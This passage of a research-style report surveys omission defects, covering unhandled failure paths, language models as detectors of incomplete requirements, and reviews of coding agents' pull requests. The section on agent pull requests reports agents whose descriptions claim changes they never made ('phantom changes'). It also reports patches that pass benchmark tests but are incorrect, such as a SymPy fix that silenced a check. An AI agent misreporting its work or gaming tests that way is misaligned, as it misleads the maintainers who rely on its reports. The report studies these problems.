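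Both studies predate the models of 2026. They also measured wrong choices among options that included the right answer, whereas a reviewer looking for omissions has to think of the missing requirement. The correlation could be higher or lower for omissions, but it would be a mistake to assume that two models' errors are independent without checking.

A project can check whether two models' misses are independent by giving both models documents with known omissions and counting how many each misses and how many both miss. If one model misses 60 per cent of the omissions, the other misses 50 per cent, and their misses are independent, both will miss 30 per cent. If both miss 45 per cent instead, adding the second model has reduced the share of undetected omissions by 15 points rather than 30, and any capture-recapture estimate of total omissions from the pair will be too low. The same test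 could compare adding a second model with giving the first model a second set of instructions. The Ohio State results suggest that a different procedure may add more than a different background, although those results came from human reviewers.

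## Missing error handling and unchecked failure paths

If reviewers tend to overlook the same omissions, it helps to have a method that doesn't depend on them thinking of the missing item. Such methods exist for omissions in failure paths, which are a large group. A failure path is what a program does when one of its steps fails, such as when a dispenser jams during a payout.

### Why programmers leave failure paths out

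Requirements mostly describe what should happen when an operation succeeds. One of the five withdrawal rules covers a refusal, which the bank wants, but none covers a malfunction. A single step can fail in several ways, and the right response depends on how much the program has already done. If the machine can't reach the bank, it can return the card. If the connection breaks after the machine has sent the request, someone has to find out whether the bank subtracted the money.

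Failures are also rare in tests because they often need an unusual sequence of events. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied user-reported failures in distributed systems, which run on many computers at once. They found that 77 per cent of the failures needed more than one input event, and that the order of events mattered in 88 per cent of those.

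Programming languages differ in how easily they let a programmer ignore an error. In C, a function usually reports failure through its return value, and the compiler normally accepts a call that discards it. Java uses exceptions, which are error signals that interrupt the program until a handler catches them. For many exceptions, the Java compiler requires the programmer to catch them or declare that the function passes them on. This ensures that a handler exists, but the handler can be empty. In their own error-checking tool, Yuan and colleagues found five empty handlers that they had added only to make the code compile.

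Sometimes the programmer considers the failure and dismisses it. In the database HBase, one error handler contained only the comment "Will never happen". The code above it created a time range from `timestamp` to `timestamp+1`, which fails only if the end is earlier than the start. But if `timestamp` is the largest number the variable can hold, adding 1 wraps it round to a negative number, which makes the range invalid. The developers later added proper handling.

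### Four forms

The simplest form is an unchecked return value, as in the `withdraw` function, which ignores the result of `pay`:

```python
balance = balance - amount
dispenser.pay(amount)
return balance, "paid"
```

This is an omission defect, because the repair adds a check and a response.

If `pay` raises an exception instead, the programmer can lose the error with an empty handler:

```python
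try:
    dispenser.pay(amount)
except DispenserJam:
    pass
return balance, "paid"
```

In Python, `pass` does nothing, so the customer again gets no cash and a lower balance. The repair usually adds the missing response, so this is also an omission. But without the handler, the exception would have reached the calling function, which might have been able to restore the balance. If deleting the handler is the best repair, the defect is one of commission.

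A handler can also replace the error with a default value:

```python
try:
    balance = bank.balance(card)
except ConnectionError:
    balance = 0
```

When the bank is unreachable, this machine treats the balance as zero and refuses a customer who has 100 in the account. This is strictly a commission defect, because the zero is wrong and the repair replaces it. But it often starts from an omission, because if the specification has no rule for an unreachable bank, the programmer has to make one up.

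In the fourth form, cleanup is missing on one exit path. Here a lock keeps other transactions away from the account:

```python
account.lock()
if amount > account.balance:
    return "refused"
account.balance -= amount
dispenser.pay(amount)
account.unlock()
return "paid"
```

After a refusal the account stays locked, so the customer can't try a smaller amount. This is an omission because the repair adds an `unlock`. A reader who searches for `unlock` will find one and may be satisfied. If `pay` raises an exception, the function also exits on that line without unlocking the account, though that exit isn't visible in the text. Putting `unlock` in a `finally` block, which Python runs on every exit, would fix both problems.

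### Catastrophic failures in distributed systems

Yuan and colleagues randomly sampled 198 severe failures from the issue trackers of five widely used systems for storing or processing data. Two people examined each failure separately and then agreed on a classification. They called 48 catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system.

In 92 per cent of the catastrophic failures, the software had signalled an error that needn't have been fatal and then handled it wrongly. The figure for the other failures was 25 per cent. The catastrophic ones break down as follows:

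| Problem | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| The handler caught too many kinds of error and shut the system down | 8% |
| The handler contained a "TODO" or "FIXME" note | 2% |
| The handling was wrong in a way that any test of the handler would expose | 23% |
| The handling had a more complex bug | 34% |
| The cause was something other than wrong error handling | 8% |

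Not all of the 92 per cent are omissions. Programmers had checked the error in all but one case, so unchecked return values hardly appear. Yuan and colleagues attribute this partly to the Java compiler, since four of the five systems are written in Java. The clearest omissions are the ignored errors and unfinished handlers, which make up 27 per cent of the total. In one case, HBase had to split part of a table that had grown too large. The split failed, the handler only logged a message, and HBase lost the data because it had already removed its record of the old part. The developers fixed this by adding a retry.

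Some of the complex bugs resemble the missing rule about jams. The file system HDFS keeps several copies of each block of data. In one case, a client computer with faulty memory read one copy of a block after another and reported each as corrupt. The central server had no step to verify these reports, so it marked every copy as permanently corrupt, and all users lost the data. The step was presumably missing because nobody had imagined that the client might be faulty.

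The 92 per cent may be high partly because the sampled systems are designed to survive the loss of individual machines, so a total outage usually means that some recovery step has also failed. HBase alone accounted for 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures. An older study of IBM's MVS operating system, which Yuan and colleagues cite, attributed 21 per cent of all failures and 36 per cent of high-impact failures to incorrect error recovery. Both studies associate bad error handling with the worst failures, but their estimates of its share differ widely.

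### Lost error codes and missing cleanup

Unchecked return values are much more common in C. In *EIO* (2008), Gunawi, Rubio-González and colleagues used a tool to trace 34 basic error codes through the Linux kernel's file systems and storage drivers, from the function that generated each code through the functions that passed it on. An error code is a number that a function returns to report a failure, such as a disk being unable to complete a write. Callers discarded the code in 1,153 (13 per cent) of the 9,022 calls that could return one of these codes.

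This count is conservative. The tool treated an error code as checked if any later `if` mentioned the variable that held it, even if the program then did nothing about the error. The researchers also manually removed 39 false alarms in which the caller had ignored one sign of a failure but checked another.

Programmers discarded write errors far more often than read errors (19.6 against 4.3 per cent of calls). To see whether this mattered, the researchers deliberately made disk writes fail. When a Linux file server failed to write a client's data to disk, it discarded the error codes and did not report the failure to the client. The client's own code therefore could not have handled the failure, however carefully it was written.

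Gunawi and colleagues suspected that many of these omissions were deliberate. The file system ext3, for example, ignored some write failures because it had no way to recover from them. Adding a check there would achieve little, because the design omits a way to handle the failure.

In *Error Propagation Analysis for File Systems*, Rubio González, Gunawi and colleagues (2009) also looked for error codes that a program saves and then loses. For example, if a function stores the results of two writes in the same variable without checking it in between, the result of a successful second write overwrites the error code from a failed first one. Their analysis found 312 bugs in Linux file system code.

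*Finding and preventing run-time error handling mistakes* (2004), by Westley Weimer and George Necula, is the main early measurement of missing cleanup. Their analysis treats an action such as opening a file as creating an obligation to close it. It follows every path through the code, including those created by exceptions, and reports any that end with an obligation unmet. In the locked account, it would report both the refusal and the exception from `pay`. They found over 800 mistakes in almost 4 million lines of Java, about one per 5,000 lines. The analysis can miss mistakes. It also gives some false alarms, but a few simple filters removed them.

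*Exception-Handling Bugs in Java* (Weimer, 2006) proposed a language feature called the compensation stack, which records obligations as the program runs and ensures that the program meets them. The programmer therefore doesn't have to remember each exit. `finally` provides the same benefit within a single function.

### How a tool finds a check that isn't there

A call that lacks a necessary check looks the same as a call that doesn't need one. Weimer and Necula's tool started from a rule about resources, but large systems have many rules that nobody has written down. Engler, Chen and colleagues showed in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001) how to infer such rules from the code.

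Some bug-finding tools infer programmers' beliefs from their code, and some of those beliefs can be inferred with certainty. For example, a Linux driver tested whether the pointer `card` was null, meaning that it pointed to nothing, and if so printed an error message that included data read through `card`. The test implies that `card` is null at that point, and the read implies that it isn't, so one of these beliefs must be wrong. A tool can report the contradiction without determining which.

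Other beliefs are only possible. If a call to one function is followed by a call to another, the programmer may think they belong together, or it may be a coincidence. The tool provisionally treats the pairing as a rule and counts how often the code follows it. If 999 out of 1,000 places do, the exception is probably a mistake. A standard statistic for ranking such exceptions is

$$z = \frac{e/n - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

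where n is the number of places where the rule could apply, e is the number that follow it, and p₀ is a benchmark share such as 0.9. For 999 places out of 1,000, z is about 10. For 4 out of 5 it is about −0.7, so a person going through the list would reach that case much later.

Majority inference works for error codes only when most callers save them. In Linux, 32 of 33 calls to the function `ide_setup_pci_device` saved the returned code, so the remaining call looks suspicious. But 53 of 54 calls to `unregister_filesystem` discarded the code, and a tool that follows the majority would conclude that discarding it was correct. Discarding it may well be harmless in this case. However, about 871 of the 1,153 bad calls were to functions whose callers discarded the code more than half the time, so majority inference would miss about three quarters of the bad calls. Gunawi and colleagues instead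 took their rule from the interface, requiring callers to save the error code from any function that can return one.

Aspirator, the checker that Yuan and colleagues built, also starts from the interface, because compiled Java code shows which exceptions each instruction can raise and which handler catches them. One of the bugs it found was in HDFS:

```java
try {
  journal.recoverSegments();
} catch (IOException ex) {
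}
```

The detection works roughly like this:

1. Aspirator reaches the call to `recoverSegments` and records that it can raise an `IOException`.
2. It finds the block that catches this exception and sees that the block is empty.
3. It checks whether the program deals with the error just after the block, for example by testing a variable that the `try` block should have set. Here it doesn't.
4. It checks the list of exceptions and methods that the user has told it to ignore, such as errors while closing a file during shutdown. This call isn't on the list, so Aspirator issues a warning.
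5. A person judges what the omission could do. This call recovers user data from a log of recent edits, so ignoring a failure could silently lose data.

Aspirator issued 615 warnings on nine systems with 36,745 handlers in total. Yuan and colleagues classified 121 as bugs, 379 as bad practices whose consequences they couldn't determine, and 115 (19 per cent) as false alarms. The true share of false alarms may be higher. When the researchers reported some of the bad practices to developers, the developers confirmed or fixed 58 and rejected 17. If developers rejected the unconfirmed ones at the same rate, false alarms would make up about 30 per cent of the warnings.

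Yuan and colleagues also calculate that Aspirator could have prevented a third of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems. That is weaker evidence, because they derived its rules from those same failures. The new bugs are stronger evidence, especially since most of the nine systems already used other checking tools.

Many of the false alarms arose because Aspirator doesn't analyze code across function calls, so it can't detect when a called function handles an error. It also misses a lot of bad error handling. For example, a handler that sets `balance = 0` would pass because it isn't empty and doesn't shut anything down. If `pay` didn't report jams at all, neither its interface nor most of its callers would indicate that a check was missing.

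For this reason, Yuan and colleagues also recommend code reviews that focus on error handling. Focused instructions helped reviewers in experiments by Braz and colleagues, but those experiments concerned security vulnerabilities such as missing input validation.

### Error handling in code written by language models

Language models could write too few error handlers or too many. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained in October 2025 that models seemed terrified of exceptions, however unlikely. If he is right, their code may have few unchecked calls but many handlers that hide errors. A study that counted only missing handlers would then overstate how well the models handle errors.

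CodeRabbit's *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* (2025) compared 320 open-source pull requests that AI had helped to write with 150 presumed to be human work. Gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in the AI-assisted group. But CodeRabbit counted issues raised by its own AI reviewer, which aren't confirmed defects, and it couldn't be certain who had written each change. The two groups may also have differed in task difficulty. CodeRabbit sells the reviewer, so it has an interest in the result.

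*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares pull requests by five coding agents with human ones, using measures that include the density of defect-prone patterns in the added code. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from people. An average for "AI code" may therefore depend heavily on which agents are in the sample. An empty handler is much easier to find in added code than a check that nobody wrote, so the density of defect-prone patterns isn't a count of missing handlers.

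The clearest figures on failure paths in agents' code come from *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which examined 4,882 pull requests in Java and Python, also from five agents. Error-handling constructs such as `try` and `catch` blocks were the most consistently under-tested part of the code. The share that no test executed reached 86 per cent in Java and 81 per cent in Python. These figures leave out missing handlers, because coverage measures only code that exists. Untested handlers still matter, since nearly a quarter of the catastrophic failures in distributed systems came from handlers that any test would have shown to be wrong. The study doesn't show whether people test their handlers more thoroughly than agents do.

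These results don't establish whether agents omit more or less error handling than people working in the same repositories. A better comparison would take similar tasks from the same projects and list every added call that can fail. A reviewer who didn't know whether an agent or a person wrote the code would then record whether it handles, passes on, hides or ignores each error. The rate per call matters more than the number per pull request, because changes differ in size. If an agent's change ignores errors in 2 of 20 such calls and a person's ignores them in 1 of 5, the agent has left twice as many gaps but ignored errors at half the rate.

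## Language models as detectors of incomplete requirements

Neither the withdrawal rules nor the code refers to jams, so a tool that works from the text or from common coding patterns won't report the missing rule. A language model asked what the five rules lack may well suggest one about jams, because its training text includes plenty about cash machines and their faults. It will probably suggest a dozen other rules too, and someone then has to decide which ones the bank needs.

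Researchers have tested models on three tasks that all go by the name of checking completeness:

- Judging a single requirement. The model receives one statement and decides whether part of it is missing. Rule 3, for example, doesn't specify whether the customer gets the card back after a refusal.
- Finding an absent requirement. The model receives the whole set and has to name something that no statement covers, such as the jam.
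- Comparing with an original. The model receives a complete document and a copy with parts removed, and lists what the copy lacks.

A good score on one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others. The wording of a single requirement can lead a model to the gap, and the original text contains the answer, but a model needs other knowledge to identify a requirement that is absent. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues, 2026) tested models on five kinds of requirements work, including classifying user requests and linking project documents, but not finding missing requirements. Performance depended strongly on the task, and no model was best at all five.

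### How researchers decide what is missing

To score a model, researchers need to know what the document lacks. The most direct method is to delete some requirements and check whether the model detects that they are missing. As with the planted defects in the experiments on perspective-based reading (PBR), this can overstate detection, because other passages may still refer to the deleted requirements.

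Testing a model by deleting an item can also go wrong when the item survives elsewhere in the document. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found this problem in notes of medical consultations, in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note, but only 71 of the results passed their checks. In most of the others, the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. About a third of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place. Requirements documents also contain repetition, and if a deleted requirement is still stated elsewhere, a model that correctly reports no omission is scored as having missed one.

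Testing by deletion also overstates the number of false alarms, because a real omission that the model finds is not credited unless it is on the researchers' list. The same was true for the student readers at Lund.

Expert labels avoid artificial gaps because the experts read the document as it is and record what they think is missing. But experts overlook things, so some of the model's apparent false alarms are real omissions, and its detection rate leaves out the omissions that nobody noticed. Experts also disagree. In *Demystifying Feature Requests* (K C, Ghandiparsi and colleagues, 2025), two people labeled requests for new software features in three batches. Their agreement on which requests were incomplete was 0.65, 0.40 and 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

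A third method treats whatever a later version of the specification adds as missing from the earlier one. This wrongly counts some additions as omissions, because customers change their minds and some additions weren't needed before. It also misses every omission that nobody has repaired yet. Comments under feature requests are a similar but patchy source. Seven of the 15 requests that K C and colleagues examined closely had no comments, so anyone relying on comments would have to count those seven as complete.

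### Suggesting missing words

Before chatbots, researchers used models that fill in blanks. Dipeeka Luitel, Shabnam Hassani and Mehrdad Sabetzadeh (2024), in *Improving requirements completeness*, used BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and trained to predict hidden words. Their method works roughly like this:

1. Hide one word of a requirement and have BERT propose several words for the gap.
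2. Discard the proposals that already occur in the document.
3. Use a trained filter to remove those that are unlikely to be relevant.
4. Show the rest to an analyst, who considers whether any of them points to a missing requirement.

If the word "amount" is hidden in "if the amount is greater than the balance", BERT might predict "fee", and the analyst might then notice that fees are missing from the rules. BERT is less likely to predict "jam", because none of the five rules has a place for a word about the dispenser's state.

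The researchers tested this by withholding part of a specification and counting how many proposed words appeared in the withheld part. A match is only a hint, since an analyst could see "fee" and still not think of the missing rule. K C and colleagues object that methods based on likely words can misinterpret what the requester wanted.

### Prompting against quality criteria

Newer models can apply a definition of completeness directly. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic this way. The main test set had 13 requirements for a robotic mechanism on the International Space Station, drawn at random from a NASA design challenge. Three evaluators judged each requirement separately, then together until they agreed. Their quality criteria included whether a requirement was complete, necessary, correct and unambiguous.

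Each model received the requirements, the criteria with short explanations, a description of the problem and an account of how people would use the mechanism. It returned a list of violations with reasons. The researchers ran every model 100 times. These are the median results for seven of the ten:

| Model | Released | Real issues found | Sound items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0% | 15% |
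| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 27% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 40% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 33% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 30% | 25% |

A program that flagged items at random would score the same in both columns, so GPT-5.5 did only slightly better than chance on this set. Opus 4.7 had the best balance. In a typical run it found about 10 of the 30 real issues and raised about 10 false alarms. (The abstract pairs a detection rate of 47 per cent with a false alarm rate of 11 per cent, but these belong to GPT-5 and Opus 4.7 respectively, and no model achieved both.)

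These figures cover all the criteria, and there is little evidence on completeness alone. The published rates are consistent only if the experts marked 2 of the 13 requirements as incomplete. On average, a run of Opus 4.7 found 0.8 of those two and wrongly flagged 1.4 of the other eleven. Some runs found both and some found neither, so a single run is unreliable. Repeated runs would probably find both eventually, but they would also produce more false alarms.

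All the models did better on a second set of 20 requirements, which people with no training in the subject had written for a device that fetches books for wheelchair users. GPT-5 found 61 per cent of the issues in this set and wrongly flagged only 3 per cent of the sound items. Shefa and colleagues conclude that models do better when the problems are frequent and obvious. The NASA requirements, which engineers had already used to build working designs, are closer to what a reviewer usually faces.

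These results don't show whether the models did worse than people, because the experts' agreed list was the standard and no other reviewer read the same requirements. Comparing each expert's first judgments with the agreed list would have given some idea of how much one person misses.

### Feature requests and clarifying questions

K C and colleagues collected 476 feature requests for the Android apps of Mastodon, a social network, and Signal, a messaging service. Two annotators labelled 100 of these and marked 57 as incomplete. The researchers then gave GPT-4o a definition of incompleteness and one request at a time, and told it to list the missing information or report that it had found no defect.

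GPT-4o found every incomplete request among the 70 set aside for testing, and 57 per cent of its reports agreed with the annotators. The annotators had marked 40 of the 70 as incomplete, so GPT-4o must have reported all 70. A program that labelled every request "incomplete" would have scored the same. Adding six examples to the prompt barely changed the results: GPT-4o found 98 per cent of the incomplete requests, and 59 per cent of its reports were correct.

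A model that reports every request as incomplete may still be useful if it names the right gaps. The researchers judged that it had done so for all 40 incomplete requests. But on an automatic measure of similarity, where 1 means the same content, the model's lists and the annotators' lists averaged only 0.14 to 0.27. Some of the difference comes from wording, and some probably comes from the model and the annotators listing different gaps.

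The researchers also had GPT-4o write questions that a developer could send to the person who made the request. Two of the researchers checked the 40 questions about incomplete requests and accepted all of them. However, the prompt for this test already contained the missing information and the reason it mattered, so GPT-4o only had to turn a known gap into a question, which is much easier than finding the gap.

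### What counts as a false alarm

Precision, the share of a model's reports that are correct, is the usual measure of false alarms. It is fairly easy to apply to reports of wrong statements, which someone can check, but harder to apply to reports of omissions, because more detail can always be added to a specification, whether or not it is needed.

Suppose a model suggests five additions to the withdrawal rules: what to do after a jam, what to do after a wrong PIN, a time limit on the bank's answer, a daily limit and a choice of languages. The bank needs only the first three, because its central computer already enforces a daily limit and the bank doesn't want other languages. The precision of the same five suggestions depends on what counts as correct. It is 20 per cent if the answer key contains only the jam, 60 per cent if it contains everything the bank would adopt, and 100 per cent if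 any reasonable suggestion counts.

On feature requests, 30 of the model's reports disagreed with the annotators. K C and colleagues found that 4 of these concerned bug reports misfiled as feature requests. They considered the model's points reasonable in the other 26, which often raised privacy or performance. Counting those 26 as correct raises precision from 57 to 94 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the higher one depends on the judgement of researchers who had already seen the model's arguments and may have found them easy to accept.

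Seven developers who had contributed to Signal then read three of the annotated requests. One request was for the app to show when the other person had received a text message, and the annotators had recorded two ambiguous words in it. Several developers noticed that it also lacked details of the interface, which the annotators hadn't mentioned. If a model had reported this omission, its report would have counted as a false alarm, even though developers had noticed the same problem. The developers also tended to start by asking why anyone wanted the feature, and some doubted whether one of the three requests described a feature at all. Even an accurate list of missing details is a waste of time if nobody will build what the request describes.

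One partial solution is to test the model on the same document twice, with and without a particular requirement. For example, if the model reports that a cash machine specification lacks a rule about jams only when that rule has been removed, it has detected the omission. If it reports this both times, it is producing a standard list of things that cash machines need. Nobody has to judge the model's other suggestions for this test, though a project team that uses the model still has to read them.

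### Finding an absent requirement

Parveen, Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Peers*, studied whole sets of requirements, but at the level of categories. They looked only at non-functional requirements, which set qualities such as security, performance or legal compliance. They deleted some or all of the requirements in one to three categories from each of 88 projects. The task was then to rank 11 categories by how likely each was to be missing or underrepresented.

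The simplest method compares the project with similar ones, its peers. For a category c, the score is

$$S(c) = \frac{\text{mean count of } c \text{ in the peers} - \text{count of } c \text{ in the project}}{\text{standard deviation of the peers' counts}}$$

If specifications for similar machines average 6 security requirements, with a standard deviation of 2, and this one has none, the absence of security requirements scores 3. If they average 1 legal requirement, with the same standard deviation, the absence of legal requirements scores only 0.5. Legal requirements were the hardest category to recover in the experiment, because few projects state them consistently.

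The researchers compared this score with GPT-5.1. The figures below are the chance that a method ranked a category with deletions above an untouched one, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Method | All requirements in the category deleted | Category left unusually thin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with the project's requirements | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 with the requirements and peer statistics | 0.88 | 0.64 |
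| Count score, no language model | 0.88 | 0.73 |

From the text alone, GPT-5.1 could often detect that a category was absent, but not that one was unusually thin. Statistics about the peers helped a lot. With them, the model matched a simple spreadsheet formula except on thin categories, where it still did worse. Parveen and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours the formula, because deleting requirements lowers the count it uses. A missing condition inside a requirement would leave that count unchanged.

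Categories are also too coarse to reveal many omissions. A specification with four rules about faults would look normal beside comparable specifications even if none of the four covered jams. Parveen and colleagues therefore intend the ranking to direct an analyst's attention. The analyst may confirm an omission or find that the category is irrelevant to the product.

Roles are another possible source of knowledge. A project could run several instances of a model, as in PBR, with one writing test cases and another writing servicing instructions, and collect whatever they couldn't complete. Dąbrowski and colleagues used role prompts, such as "You are a requirements analyst", in experiments on classifying and writing requirements, so the results don't show whether roles help a model find omissions.

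### Comparing with an original

Finding omissions requires no knowledge of cash machines when the original is available for comparison. An ordinary diff tool does it perfectly, but the language models of 2025 often failed. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and diffs from pull requests, then gave 14 models both versions and asked for the missing lines. They scored the answers by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the missing lines and most of the lines it reports are actually missing.

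Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, at 71.2 per cent. The highest score on pull requests was 40 per cent, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the researchers inserted lines instead of deleting them, the three models they tried scored at least 86 per cent on pull requests and over 99 per cent on poems. They suggest that deletions are harder to detect because the models rely on attention, which relates each piece of text to the others, and a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. Putting a marker wherever a line was missing raised scores by an average of 35.7 per cent.

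Both comparisons make omissions look slightly harder to detect than they are. The inserted lines came from Harry Potter, and a model can spot a sentence about wizards in a code change without consulting the original. A marker also shows where the omission is, which a reviewer wouldn't know.

The AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, ranks the same 2025 models highest. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing evaluations, reports a more recent run with a model listed as Claude 4 Sonnet. The model scored 98.6 per cent on poems and 100 per cent on number sequences. On pull requests, it scored 44.7 per cent with evaluation code written directly from the AbsenceBench paper and 23.4 per cent with code written from a structured description of it.

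The averages in *Croissant Tasks* imply that the low scores on pull requests came from wrong lines in the model's answers, not from a failure to notice missing lines. The 887 pull requests had 3.77 deleted lines each on average, or about 3,340 in total. In the better run, the model's answers averaged 13.10 lines each, or about 11,620 in total, of which 8,277 were wrong. That leaves about 3,340 correct lines, so the model found practically all the deleted ones but also listed about five wrong lines for every two correct ones. Some of the wrong lines may not be real mistakes, because AbsenceBench checks whether each line of the original appears in the answer, and a short line of code, such as a lone bracket, can easily appear inside a longer one.

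Reviewers rarely have an original that differs from the requirements only by deletions. They are more likely to have interview notes, which express the same needs in other words. A team led by Fox, of the AI evaluation company Composo, tested models on a similar task, judging medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. They showed each judge a flawed note and an intact version. Eight designs of judge gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when it was a missing one. Rewording the prompt and taking votes didn't produce usable detection.

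The model did better when it listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A version that checked each fact separately detected 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the intact ones. A version that did everything in one step detected 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent. Even the one-step version missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions, and medical notes aren't specifications. Still, the procedure suits requirements well, since a model can list the needs in interview notes and look for a rule that covers each, although it won't find a need that nobody mentioned.

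## What agent-written pull requests leave out and how they are reviewed

Someone reviewing a coding agent's pull request usually has the diff, a description the agent wrote and the task, such as a public bug report. Sometimes the task is a private prompt that the reviewer never sees. Some tools also attach a log of the commands the agent ran.

Suppose the bank asks an agent to make `withdraw` restore the balance after a jam, and the agent's description claims that the change does this and adds a test. A reviewer can find a missing test by comparing the diff with the description, and a missing refund by comparing the diff with the task. Neither comparison would reveal a failure to handle a jam after three of the five notes have come out, because the task doesn't mention that case and the agent may not have considered it. The log would show whether the agent ran any tests, but it wouldn't mention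 a case that nobody thought of.

### Descriptions that don't match the diff

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with diffs in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. All came from GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars. A program gave each pull request a score from 0 to 1:

$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t$$

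Here $s_s$ measures whether the description's length suits the size of the change, and $s_f$ measures whether the agent changed the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests. The last part, $s_t$, measures whether the wording suits the type of task. The researchers counted a score below 0.61 as high inconsistency, which applied to 406 pull requests (1.7 per cent).

The true share is probably somewhat higher. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand to check the program. Their accuracy figures imply that 42 were clearly misaligned and that the program flagged 31, 23 of them correctly. If it was equally accurate on the whole collection, about 2.4 per cent of the pull requests would be clearly misaligned. This correction is rough because the 600 weren't a simple random sample. The score is also too coarse to detect many omissions. If an agent writes that its change handles jams,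 but it edited the right file without adding a handler, the file types still match.

The researchers then sorted 432 partly or wholly misaligned pull requests into eight types, and these three were the most common:

- Phantom changes (45.4 per cent), where the description claims changes that the agent didn't make.
- Understated scope (22.0 per cent), where the description leaves out significant changes that are in the diff.
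- Placeholder or incomplete (18.8 per cent), where the description consists of generic or boilerplate text.

Only phantom changes suggest that something is missing from the code. The label "placeholder or incomplete" refers to the text of the description, not to unfinished code.

Many phantom changes may also be easy to spot. GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 highly inconsistent pull requests, and maintainers merged only 8 of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some of these were probably drafts that an agent announced and never finished. Reviewers can reject an empty diff in seconds, but it is much harder for them to notice that a change does only nine of the ten things it claims.

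Maintainers merged 28.3 per cent of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0 per cent of the others. Much of that gap comes from Copilot's pull requests; without them, the figures are about 62 and 82 per cent. Inconsistent descriptions were still associated with lower acceptance after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but maintainers may have rejected these changes for other faults.

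A pull request description that matches the diff is weak evidence that the code is complete. If the agent overlooked partial payouts, for example, the description and the diff will both omit them and still match.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Other researchers have checked agents' code against the behaviour that developers wanted. Most use SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects, or a subset of 500 called SWE-bench Verified. The agent receives an issue and the code from before the developers' fix. The benchmark then runs tests that the developers changed as part of that fix, and counts the issue as solved if the tests pass.

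Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches from three tools, whose models date from March 2025 or earlier. When they ran all of each project's tests instead of only those in the changed files, 7.8 per cent of the patches failed. They also had a language model write tests that would pass with either the agent's patch or the developers' fix and fail with the other. These tests showed different behaviour in 29.6 per cent of patches. A difference isn't always a mistake, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6 per cent of them certainly incorrect. From this they estimate that about 11 per cent of all passing patches are wrong.

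For example, a user of SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, reported that creating a point with evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, although the coordinates were ordinary integers. The check used a function that extracts the imaginary part of a number, and with evaluation off, the program treated the function's result as true whatever the number was. The developers changed the condition to test whether the imaginary part was definitely not zero. The agent instead put the whole check under `if evaluate:`, which removed the false error but also made the library accept imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, a case the benchmark's tests did not cover.

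A reviewer could easily approve this patch, since it is short and stops the reported error. Its defect is one of commission by the definition used here, because the repair would change or remove the condition that the agent added. The classification is awkward, though, because to a user, a check is missing in one situation.

Later audits with stronger tests also rejected many passing patches. *UTBoost* appeared in June 2025, so it too covers older models. Its added tests exposed errors in 92 of 584 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified (15.7 per cent) and in 170 of 599 on another subset, SWE-bench Lite (28.4 per cent). The newest audit, *SWE-ABS* by Yu, Cao and colleagues, covers 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. Strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8 per cent), and the leading agent's success rate fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent. Each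 of the three audits used different patches and methods, so the rise from 11 to 20 per cent across them doesn't mean that agents got worse.

Stricter tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so the tests can fail a different but valid solution. The issue, the merged code and the tests also don't always match. If the issue omits a case that the developers' fix handles, an agent that also omits it fails the test.

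Maintainers can judge a patch without relying on tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (second half of 2025). The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

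The maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure of the core function. An omission could come under any of these, so the categories don't show how many patches lacked something. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones. The agents had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas in an ordinary review a maintainer can ask the contributor to add a missing case. METR acknowledges that newer models may do better.

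### Who reviews agents' changes

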